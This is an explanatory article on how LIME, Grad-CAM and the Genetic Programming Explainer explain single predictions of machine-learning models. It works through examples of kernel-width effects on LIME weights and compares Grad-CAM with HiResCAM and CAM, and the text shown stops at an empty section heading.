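# How LIME, Grad-CAM and Genetic Programming Explainers Account for a Single Prediction

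## What does an explanation of one prediction try to show?

Local post hoc explanation methods try to show why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that grew because many of the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, make too many small calculations for anyone to follow. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) introduced the Genetic Programming Explainer (GPX).

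### What "why" can mean

Ribeiro and colleagues gave Inception, an image classifier from Google, a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to classes from a fixed list, usually with a number for each class. Inception's top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), so its first choice was wrong. An explanation of this prediction tries to show why Inception chose electric guitar.

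An engineer with the network's files could explain the prediction by writing out all the arithmetic from the pixels to the 0.32 probability. That explanation would be complete, but almost no one could use it. Another explanation could trace the prediction to the training photographs and their labels. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know which part of this picture had counted towards "electric guitar", and the LIME explanation highlighted the fretboard. The error then seems understandable, since acoustic and electric guitars have much the same fretboard.

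Which of these answers is useful depends on who is asking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a bank's loan-risk model. The clerk who enters applications needs to know what the system does, such as what format it takes for the date of birth and what number it outputs. The loan officer needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a low income was the reason, an examiner wants to know whether the model ties a foreign birthplace to risk, and the engineers need to know which internal variables they could change. Zednik counts all of these answers as legitimate explanations. LIME, Grad-CAM and GPX mostly suit the applicant, the loan officer and the examiner, because they explain an output by pointing to things a person can recognise in the input, such as words, patches of a photograph or a blood measurement. They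 are less useful to the engineers because none of them gives a step-by-step account of the computation.

The explanation is also about the model and leaves the world alone. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws this distinction, and it is easy to lose. Ferreira and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how far diabetes would progress. For one patient GPX produced the formula

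−67.934 × S6 + bmi + 158.525

where bmi is body mass index and S6 is a blood measurement. They read it as showing that a lower body mass index matters for slowing that patient's disease. The formula supports less than that. It describes how the forest's output moves near this patient's data, and whether losing weight would slow the disease is a medical question that needs evidence about patients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that importance scores for features become causal only under assumptions about where the data came from, which researchers rarely state.

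An explanation of one model's prediction does not carry over to another model that predicts equally well. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) fitted small prediction layers on top of several ready-made image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. Several of these models reached about 80% of the highest correlation with human ratings that the noise in those ratings allowed, but heat maps from different network designs agreed only weakly in most cases.

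### Scores, surrogates and feature maps

A neural network classifier's raw output for each class is a score, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, such as the 0.32, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, the top class gets a probability of 0.67. If the middle score falls to 0, that probability rises to 0.79, although the top class's score is still 2. This matters when reading an explanation because LIME normally explains a class's probability and Grad-CAM its score. Covering the body of the acoustic guitar could raise the probability of "electric guitar" just by lowering another class's score.

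A black box is a model whose reasoning people cannot read from its parts. The forest that Ferreira and colleagues explained had 2,000 trees, and anyone could print every branching rule in it and still not see how the rules combined into one number. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, which leaves the accurate model unchanged. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that such an explanation may not reflect the model's actual reasons for the prediction. A short decision tree needs no such procedure, since a reader can trace the path from input to output.

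A local explanation covers only one of a model's predictions. Ferreira and colleagues explained two house prices that the same forest had predicted from Boston data, using a separate formula for each. The formula for one house used the town's pupil–teacher ratio and nitric oxide level. The other formula also used the pupil–teacher ratio, but it had two new variables in place of the nitric oxide level. Neither formula summarises the whole forest, as a global explanation would have to.

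LIME and GPX explore how a model behaves near an input by running it on perturbations, which are altered copies of that input, and recording the outputs. LIME makes its copies by switching off interpretable components, which are parts a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels). GPX shifts the numerical variables by random amounts to produce a set of points around the input, called the noise set. Each method then fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original model near that input. LIME's surrogate is a weighted sum with few terms, while GPX uses an evolutionary search to build a formula.

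Grad-CAM works with numbers from inside a convolutional neural network, a kind of network designed for images, and uses no perturbations or surrogate. The network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over the picture. At each position a filter produces one number, called an activation, which is high where the local pattern matches the weights. The grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, and by the late layers a filter may respond to something like a part of an object. The later maps are also smaller. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the last convolutional maps measure 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block about 16 pixels across in a photograph 224 pixels wide. These maps are coarse, but they keep the layout of the picture, which the fully connected layers after them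 lose.

The other quantity is the gradient, which measures how fast the class score would change if the activation in one cell of one feature map rose slightly. With a gradient of 0.3, an increase of 0.1 in the activation adds about 0.03 to the score. The software that trains neural networks can compute the gradient for every cell in a single backward pass.

### The question behind each method

People use LIME to find which parts of the input change the output when removed. If greying out the fretboard tends to lower the probability of "electric guitar", regardless of which other patches are grey, LIME gives the fretboard a positive weight.

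Grad-CAM shows where activation in a late layer counts towards a class. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. These maps locate the evidence but don't show what the network does with it, which is Rudin's objection to heat maps in general. She gives the example of a husky photograph for which another heat-map technique produced nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

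With GPX the aim is a formula that reproduces the model's outputs near the input. For the first Boston house it was

price ≈ (pupil–teacher ratio)² × nitric oxides / 28.390

and a reader can differentiate this to find how much the predicted price shifts with each variable.

Explanations that answer different questions can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a one-variable model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), at x = 1. Removing x by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. But the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, because the curve has flattened out there, so by that measure x hardly matters. A formula fitted to points close to x = 1 might be little more than the constant 0.99. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer instead of at the input, but a class score can flatten out with respect to an activation in the same way.

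Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share underlying choices, such as what counts as removing a feature. This is a good reason not to treat every mismatch between a LIME explanation and a Grad-CAM map as an error in one of them, but either could still be wrong about what it is meant to show.

### Opaque models and sealed models

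Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A secret function need not be complicated. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately. It is clearer to call a model "opaque" if people cannot understand how it works and "sealed" if they cannot inspect it.

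LIME and GPX need only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, so they can explain a model that runs on somebody else's server. GPX also uses the training data to set the spread of its noise set, so an outsider would need some of that data or a sensible guess at the spread. Grad-CAM needs the activations of a convolutional layer and the gradients of the class score, so its user must have the network itself. Even with full access to the model, Grad-CAM cannot explain a random forest, which has no feature maps. Where Grad-CAM does apply, the extra access makes it faster, because it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image, while LIME and GPX have to query the model many times for each explanation.

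### Fidelity, faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on sampled points near the input. If a surrogate gives the same class as the model on 90 of 100 such points, its fidelity on that sample is 90%. Grad-CAM doesn't use a surrogate, so this measure doesn't apply to it.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on. High fidelity, meaning a close match to the model's predictions, does not guarantee this. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, not race. Race correlates with both in the data, so a surrogate built on race could match the predictions fairly well. But its explanation, that the original model predicts re-arrest because the person is black, would be false.

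The research papers do not distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful when it matches the model's behaviour near the input, and Ferreira and colleagues write that an explainer "understands" a model when its error on the noise set is small. Both describe fidelity, which anyone can compute by comparing outputs. Faithfulness is much harder to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. One common proxy is to delete the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes.

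Plausibility is whether an explanation looks right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an invented text explainer that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the word highlights more convincing, trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. An explanation can also look wrong and be accurate. In the formula for the first Boston house, the price rises with air pollution and with the number of pupils per teacher, though most buyers would expect it to fall. The formula may still accurately describe how the forest behaves around that house, but only tests on the forest could show whether it does.

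Stability is whether repeated runs, or nearly identical inputs, give nearly the same explanation. For nearby inputs, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, measure it by the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ close to x, where e(x) is the list of importances for x. A lower value means a more stable explanation. Suppose a refused loan comes with importances of 0.8 for age, 0 for income and −0.2 for education. A second applicant, whose data lie a distance of 0.01 away, also gets a refusal, but with 0.2 for age and the rest unchanged. The explanation has moved by 0.6, and the ratio is 60. An explainer that returned the same list for every applicant would score a perfect zero, so a good result on this measure is no evidence of faithfulness.

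## How does LIME find which parts of an input matter?

LIME's explanation of a prediction is the set of weights in its surrogate model. Every step in finding these weights requires the user or the software to choose a setting, and some of these settings can reverse the sign of a weight.

### From one input to a table of ones and zeros

LIME first divides the input into interpretable components, which are the distinct words of a text or the superpixels of a photograph. The classifier may use different features, such as a list of numbers for each word or three colour values for each pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe the input in two ways, writing x for the version that goes into the classifier and x′ for a list of ones and zeros that records which components are present. For the original input, x′ is all ones because every component is present.

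LIME then makes the perturbations by picking at random how many components to keep, and then which ones. Each perturbation also has two descriptions: z′, its list of ones and zeros, and z, the altered text or picture itself. To remove a superpixel, LIME paints it grey. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that LIME removes a word everywhere it occurs, so a review that contains "good" ten times loses all ten at once.

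LIME runs the classifier on each z and records f(z), the probability of the class that the user wants to explain. A user who asks about three classes gets three separate explanations. These can share one set of perturbations, because the classifier returns the probabilities of all classes together. LIME's module for tables, *lime tabular*, shares them in this way.

LIME now has a table with one row per perturbation. Each row holds a one or a zero for every component, followed by the classifier's output. The remaining problem is a regression, which LIME can solve without using the classifier again.

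### Weighting the copies and fitting the sum

A copy of a review that has lost one word says more about the classifier's behaviour near that review than a copy that has lost forty. LIME therefore gives each perturbation a weight from a proximity kernel, a function that falls as the distance from the original grows:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. An unchanged copy has a weight of 1, and when σ is small, only copies very close to the original have much weight.

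The released software for text uses the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros as D, which equals 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept. It also divides by 2σ² instead of σ², which only rescales the width. At the default width of 0.25, a copy has a weight of 0.98 if it has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 if it has lost half and 0.02 if it has lost nine tenths. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, so removing "the" lowers it as much as removing "not".

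The general definition of a LIME explanation is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

where

- f is the classifier, or more exactly its probability for one class;
- G is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is one member of it;
- L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f on the perturbations, with π_x setting how much each one counts;
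- Ω is the complexity of g, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

The explanation ξ(x) is the g with the lowest total, L + Ω. Minimizing L alone might select a surrogate with hundreds of terms, too many to be of much use to a reader, and minimizing Ω alone would select an empty one.

Ribeiro and colleagues then fill in the general form. G becomes the linear models, in which g(z′) is a weighted sum of the ones and zeros, and L becomes the weighted squared loss

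L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with the sum running over all the perturbations. They set Ω to zero if g uses at most K components and to infinity if it uses more, so K is a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

### A two-word example

For example, a hypothetical film-review classifier might receive the two-word review "not good". Keeping or removing each word gives only four versions, so LIME can use each one once instead of sampling at random. In this example, the kernel multiplies a version's weight by w for each word removed.

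| Version | "not" | "good" | Probability of "positive" | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | w |
| good | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | w |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | w² |

The surrogate has a constant, a weight for "not" and a weight for "good". The trouble is that "good" has two different effects. When "not" is there, adding "good" lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1, a change of −0.2. When "not" is missing, adding "good" raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. A linear surrogate has room for only one number, and least squares makes it an average of the two effects. The first effect gets a share of 1/(1 + w) and the second a share of w/(1 + w), so the weight of "good" is

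−0.2 + 0.6w / (1 + w)

At w = 1, where all four versions count equally, this is +0.1. It falls to zero at w = 0.5 and to −0.1 at w = 0.2. The classifier and the review stay the same, and w shrinks only because the kernel is narrower. The weight of "not" stays negative, at −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7 for the same three values of w.

Both signs are calculated correctly. When w is near zero, the weight describes the effect of removing "good" from this particular phrase, but when w = 1, it describes the average effect of "good" over every version, including those without "not". A reader who sees only the bar chart can't tell which effect it shows.

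The surrogate's errors give some warning. At w = 1 it misses all four probabilities by 0.15. At w = 0.2 it is close for the original review, predicting 0.117 where the classifier gives 0.1, but it predicts 0.917 for the empty review, where the classifier gives 0.5. A common measure of fit is R², the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. With the kernel weights included, R² is 0.74 for the surrogate that gives "good" a positive weight and 0.91 for the one that gives it a negative weight, and many people would accept either figure.

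### Keeping only K components

If K is 1 in this example, LIME keeps "not" and drops "good". The choice is much harder for a real input. An image with 72 superpixels has over 500 billion possible sets of ten, so LIME cannot fit a surrogate to each one and pick the best.

LIME selects K components with a shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a regression with a penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the weights. When the penalty is heavy enough, every weight is zero. As the penalty falls, components enter the model, roughly in order of how much they help the fit, and LIME stops when K of them are in. The penalty also shrinks the weights of these components, so LIME discards those weights and refits the K components by least squares without a penalty. This gives a good set of K components, though not always the best one.

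Researchers who report using "LIME with default settings" have not run quite the algorithm in the 2016 paper, because the released software selects components differently by default. According to the official LIME documentation, the software uses forward selection when the user asks for six components or fewer, adding them to the model one at a time. For longer explanations, it fits all the components together and keeps those with the largest product of weight and original value. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large weights. The Lasso path remains an option.

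### The guitar and the Labrador

For the photograph of the dog with the acoustic guitar, f(z) is Inception's probability for one class, starting with "electric guitar". Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10, displayed the superpixels with positive weights and greyed out the rest. They then did the same for "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador". They judged the patches for all three classes natural to a human eye, including the fretboard for "electric guitar".

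This kind of display leaves out the superpixels that counted against a class. By default, the software also leaves them out and shows only the five superpixels with the largest positive weights.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the other defaults of the image version. An algorithm called quickshift forms the superpixels by grouping pixels that are close in colour and position. In each altered picture, every superpixel has a 50% chance of being kept, and those removed are filled with their own average colour instead of a standard grey. The software makes 1,000 such pictures.

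Because coin tosses decide which superpixels are removed, the "neighbourhood" of a photograph is in practice a collection of pictures with about half their patches blurred into flat colour. With 72 superpixels, about 95% of the copies lose between 28 and 44 of them, and a copy missing only two or three almost never turns up. At the default width, nearly all the copies have kernel weights between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the kernel does little to distinguish between them.

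Classifiers rarely see pictures with parts removed during training. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) treats this as a fault in LIME and proposes a variant, LIME-G, which uses a second model to fill each gap with a plausible background. This makes the pictures more realistic, but it also changes what the weights mean, because the fretboard's weight now measures the effect of having the fretboard there instead of whatever the second model would generate in its place.

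### Bins for numbers in a table

Because a numerical value such as blood pressure can't be deleted the way a word can, the released LIME software divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The component is then whether a value falls in the same bin as the value in the input being explained. An explanation might be that a body mass index between two limits raised the prediction, which is easier to read than just a weight for body mass index.

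To make a perturbation, the software picks a bin for each column at random, weighted by how many training rows fall in each bin. It then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The column gets a one if the bin matches the input's own and a zero if it doesn't. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the perturbations come from the whole range of the data rather than clustering around the input, so any locality has to come from the kernel. They also point out that because the software draws each column separately, it ignores correlations between columns and can produce a row with the height of a child and the weight of a large adult.

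As in the "not good" example, the kernel multiplies a row's weight by a fixed factor for each column that has changed bin. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which makes the definition of "near" very loose. In a table with ten columns, the factor is about 0.91 per changed column, so a row in which all ten have changed bin still has a weight of 0.41.

Binning also discards the exact values of the input. Two patients who fall in the same bins on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions. Nearly identical patients on either side of a bin edge can get quite different explanations. Users can narrow the bins or turn binning off, and turning it off also lets them centre the perturbations on the input.

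### What the weights settle on

With few perturbations the weights vary from run to run. As the number grows they approach fixed values, and Garreau, working with von Luxburg on tables and with Mardaoui on text and images, found formulas for those values. The formulas are long, but they become simple when the kernel is very wide. For tables and images the weight of a component is then

average output when the component is present − average output when it is absent

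with both averages over LIME's own perturbations. The "not good" example agrees with this at w = 1. The two versions with "good" average 0.5, the two without it average 0.4, and the weight is +0.1. For text the formula is slightly different, and compares the average output when a word is present with the typical average when other words are.

Some results are reassuring. LIME gives zero weight to a column the model never uses. Its explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, which is useful for random forests because they average the outputs of many trees. Mardaoui and Garreau also tested a small decision tree that returns 1 for a review if it contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave large weights to those three words and almost no weight to the other 32. For a linear model of text, LIME's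 weight for a word was about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's value in the input. These cases are easy, but if LIME failed on them, it would be hard to trust on a deep network.

The image results are more mixed. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is lit. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1. If the shape spreads over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), because the detector outputs 1 only when all the others are also present. Dividing the same shape among four superpixels therefore gives each a weight of about 1/8, even though the detector still relies on the shape just as completely.

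Their formula also implies that an important patch can get a weight near zero if its replacement looks much like the original. For example, filling a patch of clear blue sky with its average colour barely changes it. A user can test for this by running LIME again with a different fill colour.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that when a model's output changes smoothly with the pixels, LIME's weights resemble those of integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient of the output along a path from the replacement picture to the original. Summing the integrated gradients over a superpixel approximates LIME's weight for that superpixel.

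The proofs hold only with far more perturbations than anyone uses. For images, the number required contains the factor e^(4/σ²), which at the default width of σ = 0.25 is e^64, or about 6 × 10^27. But in experiments, the formulas matched LIME's weights with only 1,000 perturbations for images and 5,000 for text, so they seem to describe LIME well in normal use, at least for the simple models tested.

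### How a setting can erase or reverse a weight

The first of these analyses was Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*. It covers a simplified version of LIME for tables, in which the kernel uses the real distance between rows. They gave it a model with ten columns that uses only two of them:

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 to the first column, −4.1 to the second and zero to the other eight. It found the right columns and the right signs, but the two weights differ greatly in size even though the model relies equally on both columns. Changing the width to 0.53 made the second column's weight disappear.

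The reason lies in the bins. For a linear model, the weight of a column depends on how far its average value inside the input's bin differs from its average value outside it. The kernel affects both averages, because it pulls the centre of the weighted perturbations away from the mean of the data and towards the input. If that centre lands exactly in the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the weight is zero, however large the model's coefficient is. This happens when

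σ² = s² · (v − m) / (m − μ)

where v is the input's value in the column, m is the midpoint of its bin, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the data. It can only happen if the midpoint lies between the mean and the value. For a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value of 0.43 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67, and the width that erases it is about 0.53.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that when the default software explains a linear model, the kernel width has no effect on the weights that LIME approaches as it draws more samples. The number of bins each column is divided into does have an effect, and can reduce a column's weight to zero. Suppose a column's values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5. The average there is 2.5 and the average over the other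 three bins is about −0.8, so the column's weight is the model's coefficient times the difference, about 3.3. With five bins, the value falls in the middle bin, from −2 to 2. The averages inside and outside that bin are both zero, so the weight is zero. They ran a similar test with ten columns, where moving from four bins to five brought every weight in the explanation close to zero.

For nonlinear models, the kernel width matters in the default software too. With a smooth nonlinear model trained on measurements of wine, the weight of one of the first four columns changed sign as the width grew. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same with text. In one document, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. The "not good" example shows how this can happen, since a wider kernel brings in more versions of the text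 with other words missing.

Garreau and von Luxburg advise users of the table version to keep the kernel wide, because all the weights shrink to zero as the kernel narrows, and the odd behaviour seems to occur at small widths. This is sensible if the aim is a stable answer, but widening the kernel also averages over inputs that are less and less like the one being explained. In the two-word example, the wide kernel makes "good" count as praise in "not good". Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width for text and are not satisfied with the default.

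Later researchers have not settled how to choose the kernel width. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) list fourteen variants of LIME, including their own. One of them, OptiLIME, automatically searches for a width that balances a close fit against stable results, but it requires a lot of computation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos still describe the kernel width, the distance measure and the way of making perturbations as hard to tune. Until someone finds a better rule, the practical course is to run LIME at several widths and put little trust in any weight that changes sign.

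### Limits that the authors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. The first is that the components may not be able to express what the classifier relies on. Their example is a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Every superpixel has that tone, and hiding some of them leaves it in the rest, so a list of present and absent superpixels can't show that the colour of the whole picture was the reason. LIME will still return K superpixels for such a picture, and the result will look like any other explanation.

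The other weakness is that a classifier may be strongly nonlinear even close to the input, so that no linear surrogate with a few terms is faithful to it. The phrase "not good" is a mild case, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, suggests measuring the surrogate's fit on the perturbations and showing the result to the user, and the software returns an R² value with every explanation. The paper also suggests that a poor fit could be a reason to switch to another kind of surrogate, such as a tree, which several later variants use.

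Dividing an image into superpixels can itself cause problems. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which used medical images, found that the automatic division goes wrong when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, or when a pattern such as a zebra's stripes breaks up the surface. The algorithm groups pixels without taking into account what they depict, so one superpixel can contain half a lesion and some healthy skin. The LIMEcraft tool lets users draw the regions by hand, which should make them more meaningful but also lets users' expectations influence what the explanation can show.

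Speed was a practical limit in 2016. The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of perturbations and how long the classifier takes to process each one, not on the size of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

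## How does Grad-CAM turn gradients into a heat map?

Unlike LIME, Grad-CAM runs the network only once, on the original picture, and then works backwards from one class score to the last convolutional layer. After that, it produces the heat map by averaging, multiplying and adding.

### From a class score to a picture

The user first runs the picture through the network, and the software saves the class scores and the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. The user then picks a class c, usually the one with the highest score, though any class can be used. Its score, y^c, is the value before the softmax is applied.

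Next, a backward pass gives the gradient of y^c for every cell of every feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG has 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells, which makes about 100,000 gradients. Grad-CAM reduces them to one weight per map by averaging:

α_k^c = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij

Here A^k_ij is the activation in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells in a map, 196 for VGG. A positive weight means that raising every activation in the map by the same small amount would raise the class score.

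Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them all up and sets the negative totals to zero:

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c · A^k )

The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because they want to show only what supports the class, and they expect negative cells to belong mostly to other things in the picture.

The result is still a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. The software enlarges it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. It then rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and lays them over the photograph as colours.

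Because of the rescaling, almost every map has a bright spot, however low the class score is. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10^−20. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, which is fair if the aim is to find the dog. But it also means a bright patch is not evidence that the network gave the class a high probability.

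### Two feature maps by hand

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has only two feature maps, each 2×2. Map 1 has activations [[2,0],[0,4]], with the top row first, and gradients [[1,1],[1,−1]]. Map 2 has activations [[0,2],[0,0]] and a gradient of −0.5 in every cell.

The weight of map 1 is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the weight of map 2 is −0.5. The table shows each cell's Grad-CAM total before negative values are set to zero. The last column shows the total from a different rule, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the map's average gradient.

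| Cell | Map 1: activation, gradient | Map 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM total | Cell-by-cell total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2, 1 | 0, −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 0, 1 | 2, −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1 | 0, −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4, −1 | 0, −0.5 | 2 | −4 |

With the negative values removed, Grad-CAM gives [[1,0],[0,2]] and the cell-by-cell rule gives [[2,0],[0,0]]. The bottom right cell is the brightest in the Grad-CAM map, but map 1 has a gradient of −1 there, so increasing map 1's activation in that cell would lower the class score. Grad-CAM highlights the cell because map 1's average gradient is positive, and that average comes largely from two cells where map 1 has no activation.

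This can happen in a real network if the later layers treat the same pattern differently in different places. For example, a filter might respond to smooth blue areas. The later layers might raise the "airliner" score for blue at the top of a picture and lower it for blue at the bottom, which is more likely to be water. Grad-CAM uses only one weight for the filter's whole map, so it treats sky and water alike.

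Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version of Grad-CAM that negates every gradient. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because it is meant to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident of the class. If the class is "cat", such a region might be a dog next to the cat. In the two-map example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.5, and the map is [[0,1],[0,0]]. It correctly marks the top right cell, where map 2 counts against the class. The bottom right cell counts against the class more heavily, but the map misses it for the same reason that ordinary Grad-CAM marks it.

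### CAM, HiResCAM and when they agree

The cell-by-cell rule is called HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed it as a repair for the averaging step:

H^c = ReLU( Σ_k (∂y^c / ∂A^k) ⊙ A^k )

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. Their argument is strongest for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. The class score is then a constant plus the sum of every activation times its own weight, and the gradient for a cell is simply that weight. Each product of gradient and activation is therefore exactly what the cell adds to the score. If the two maps in the example fed such a layer, they would contribute 2 − 1 − 4 = −3 to the class score. The HiResCAM totals add up to −3 as well, while the Grad-CAM totals add up to +2.

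For some networks the two methods give the same map. These are the networks that class activation mapping (CAM) was made for, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2016. In such a network, a step called global average pooling replaces each final feature map with its average, and one layer multiplies the averages by weights w_k^c and adds them up. Leaving out any constant, the class score is

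y^c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j [ Σ_k w_k^c · A^k_ij ]

The second form only changes the order of the sums. The part in square brackets has one value per cell, and these values are the CAM heat map. CAM needs no gradients because the weights w_k^c are already in the network.

Here the gradient of y^c is w_k^c/Z in every cell of map k, so its average, the Grad-CAM weight, is also w_k^c/Z. Grad-CAM's totals are therefore CAM's divided by Z, and the software removes this factor when it rescales the map. In this sense, CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. HiResCAM multiplies by the same gradients, so it gives the same map. In the example, the gradient is −0.5 everywhere in map 2, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ only in the contribution of map 1.

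Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with this structure, so their criticism of Grad-CAM makes no difference at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet. It does matter for earlier layers of any network, and for VGG, whose fully connected layers have a separate weight for each cell. But they say that HiResCAM has no guarantee either when a network has more than one fully connected layer, and VGG has three. The gradients then describe only the effect of small changes to the current activations, so multiplying them by the activations may not give each cell's contribution to the score.

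In most networks nobody knows which parts of a picture count, so it is hard to tell how wrong a heat map is. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, avoided this problem by building a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They trained a variant of VGG in which the weights from the lower nine rows of the final 14 by 14 maps stayed at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, have no effect on any class score. The network still ranked the right class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet validation pictures, compared with 90.4% without this restriction.

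They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one of them in the strip that the network cannot use. On average, the part of the Grad-CAM map inside the strip had about 22% of the whole map's strength, measured by the square root of the summed squares. For HiResCAM, the figure was exactly zero, because the gradients for the disconnected cells are zero.

HiResCAM had a different fault in this test. Its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the picture, although the network could use more than half of that area. A cell in a late layer depends on a region much larger than its own block of pixels, so cells above the cut are still affected by pixels below it. Both methods draw the evidence at the cell's own position, so a blank area, even in a HiResCAM map, does not prove that the pixels under it had no influence.

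Draelos and Carin also show chest CT scans in which the Grad-CAM maps for two lung abnormalities fell on the heart and the body wall, while the HiResCAM maps from the same network fell on the lungs. The algebra, where it applies, is a better reason to believe the HiResCAM maps than their plausible location, since the network could have learned to use the wrong organ.

### Finding objects

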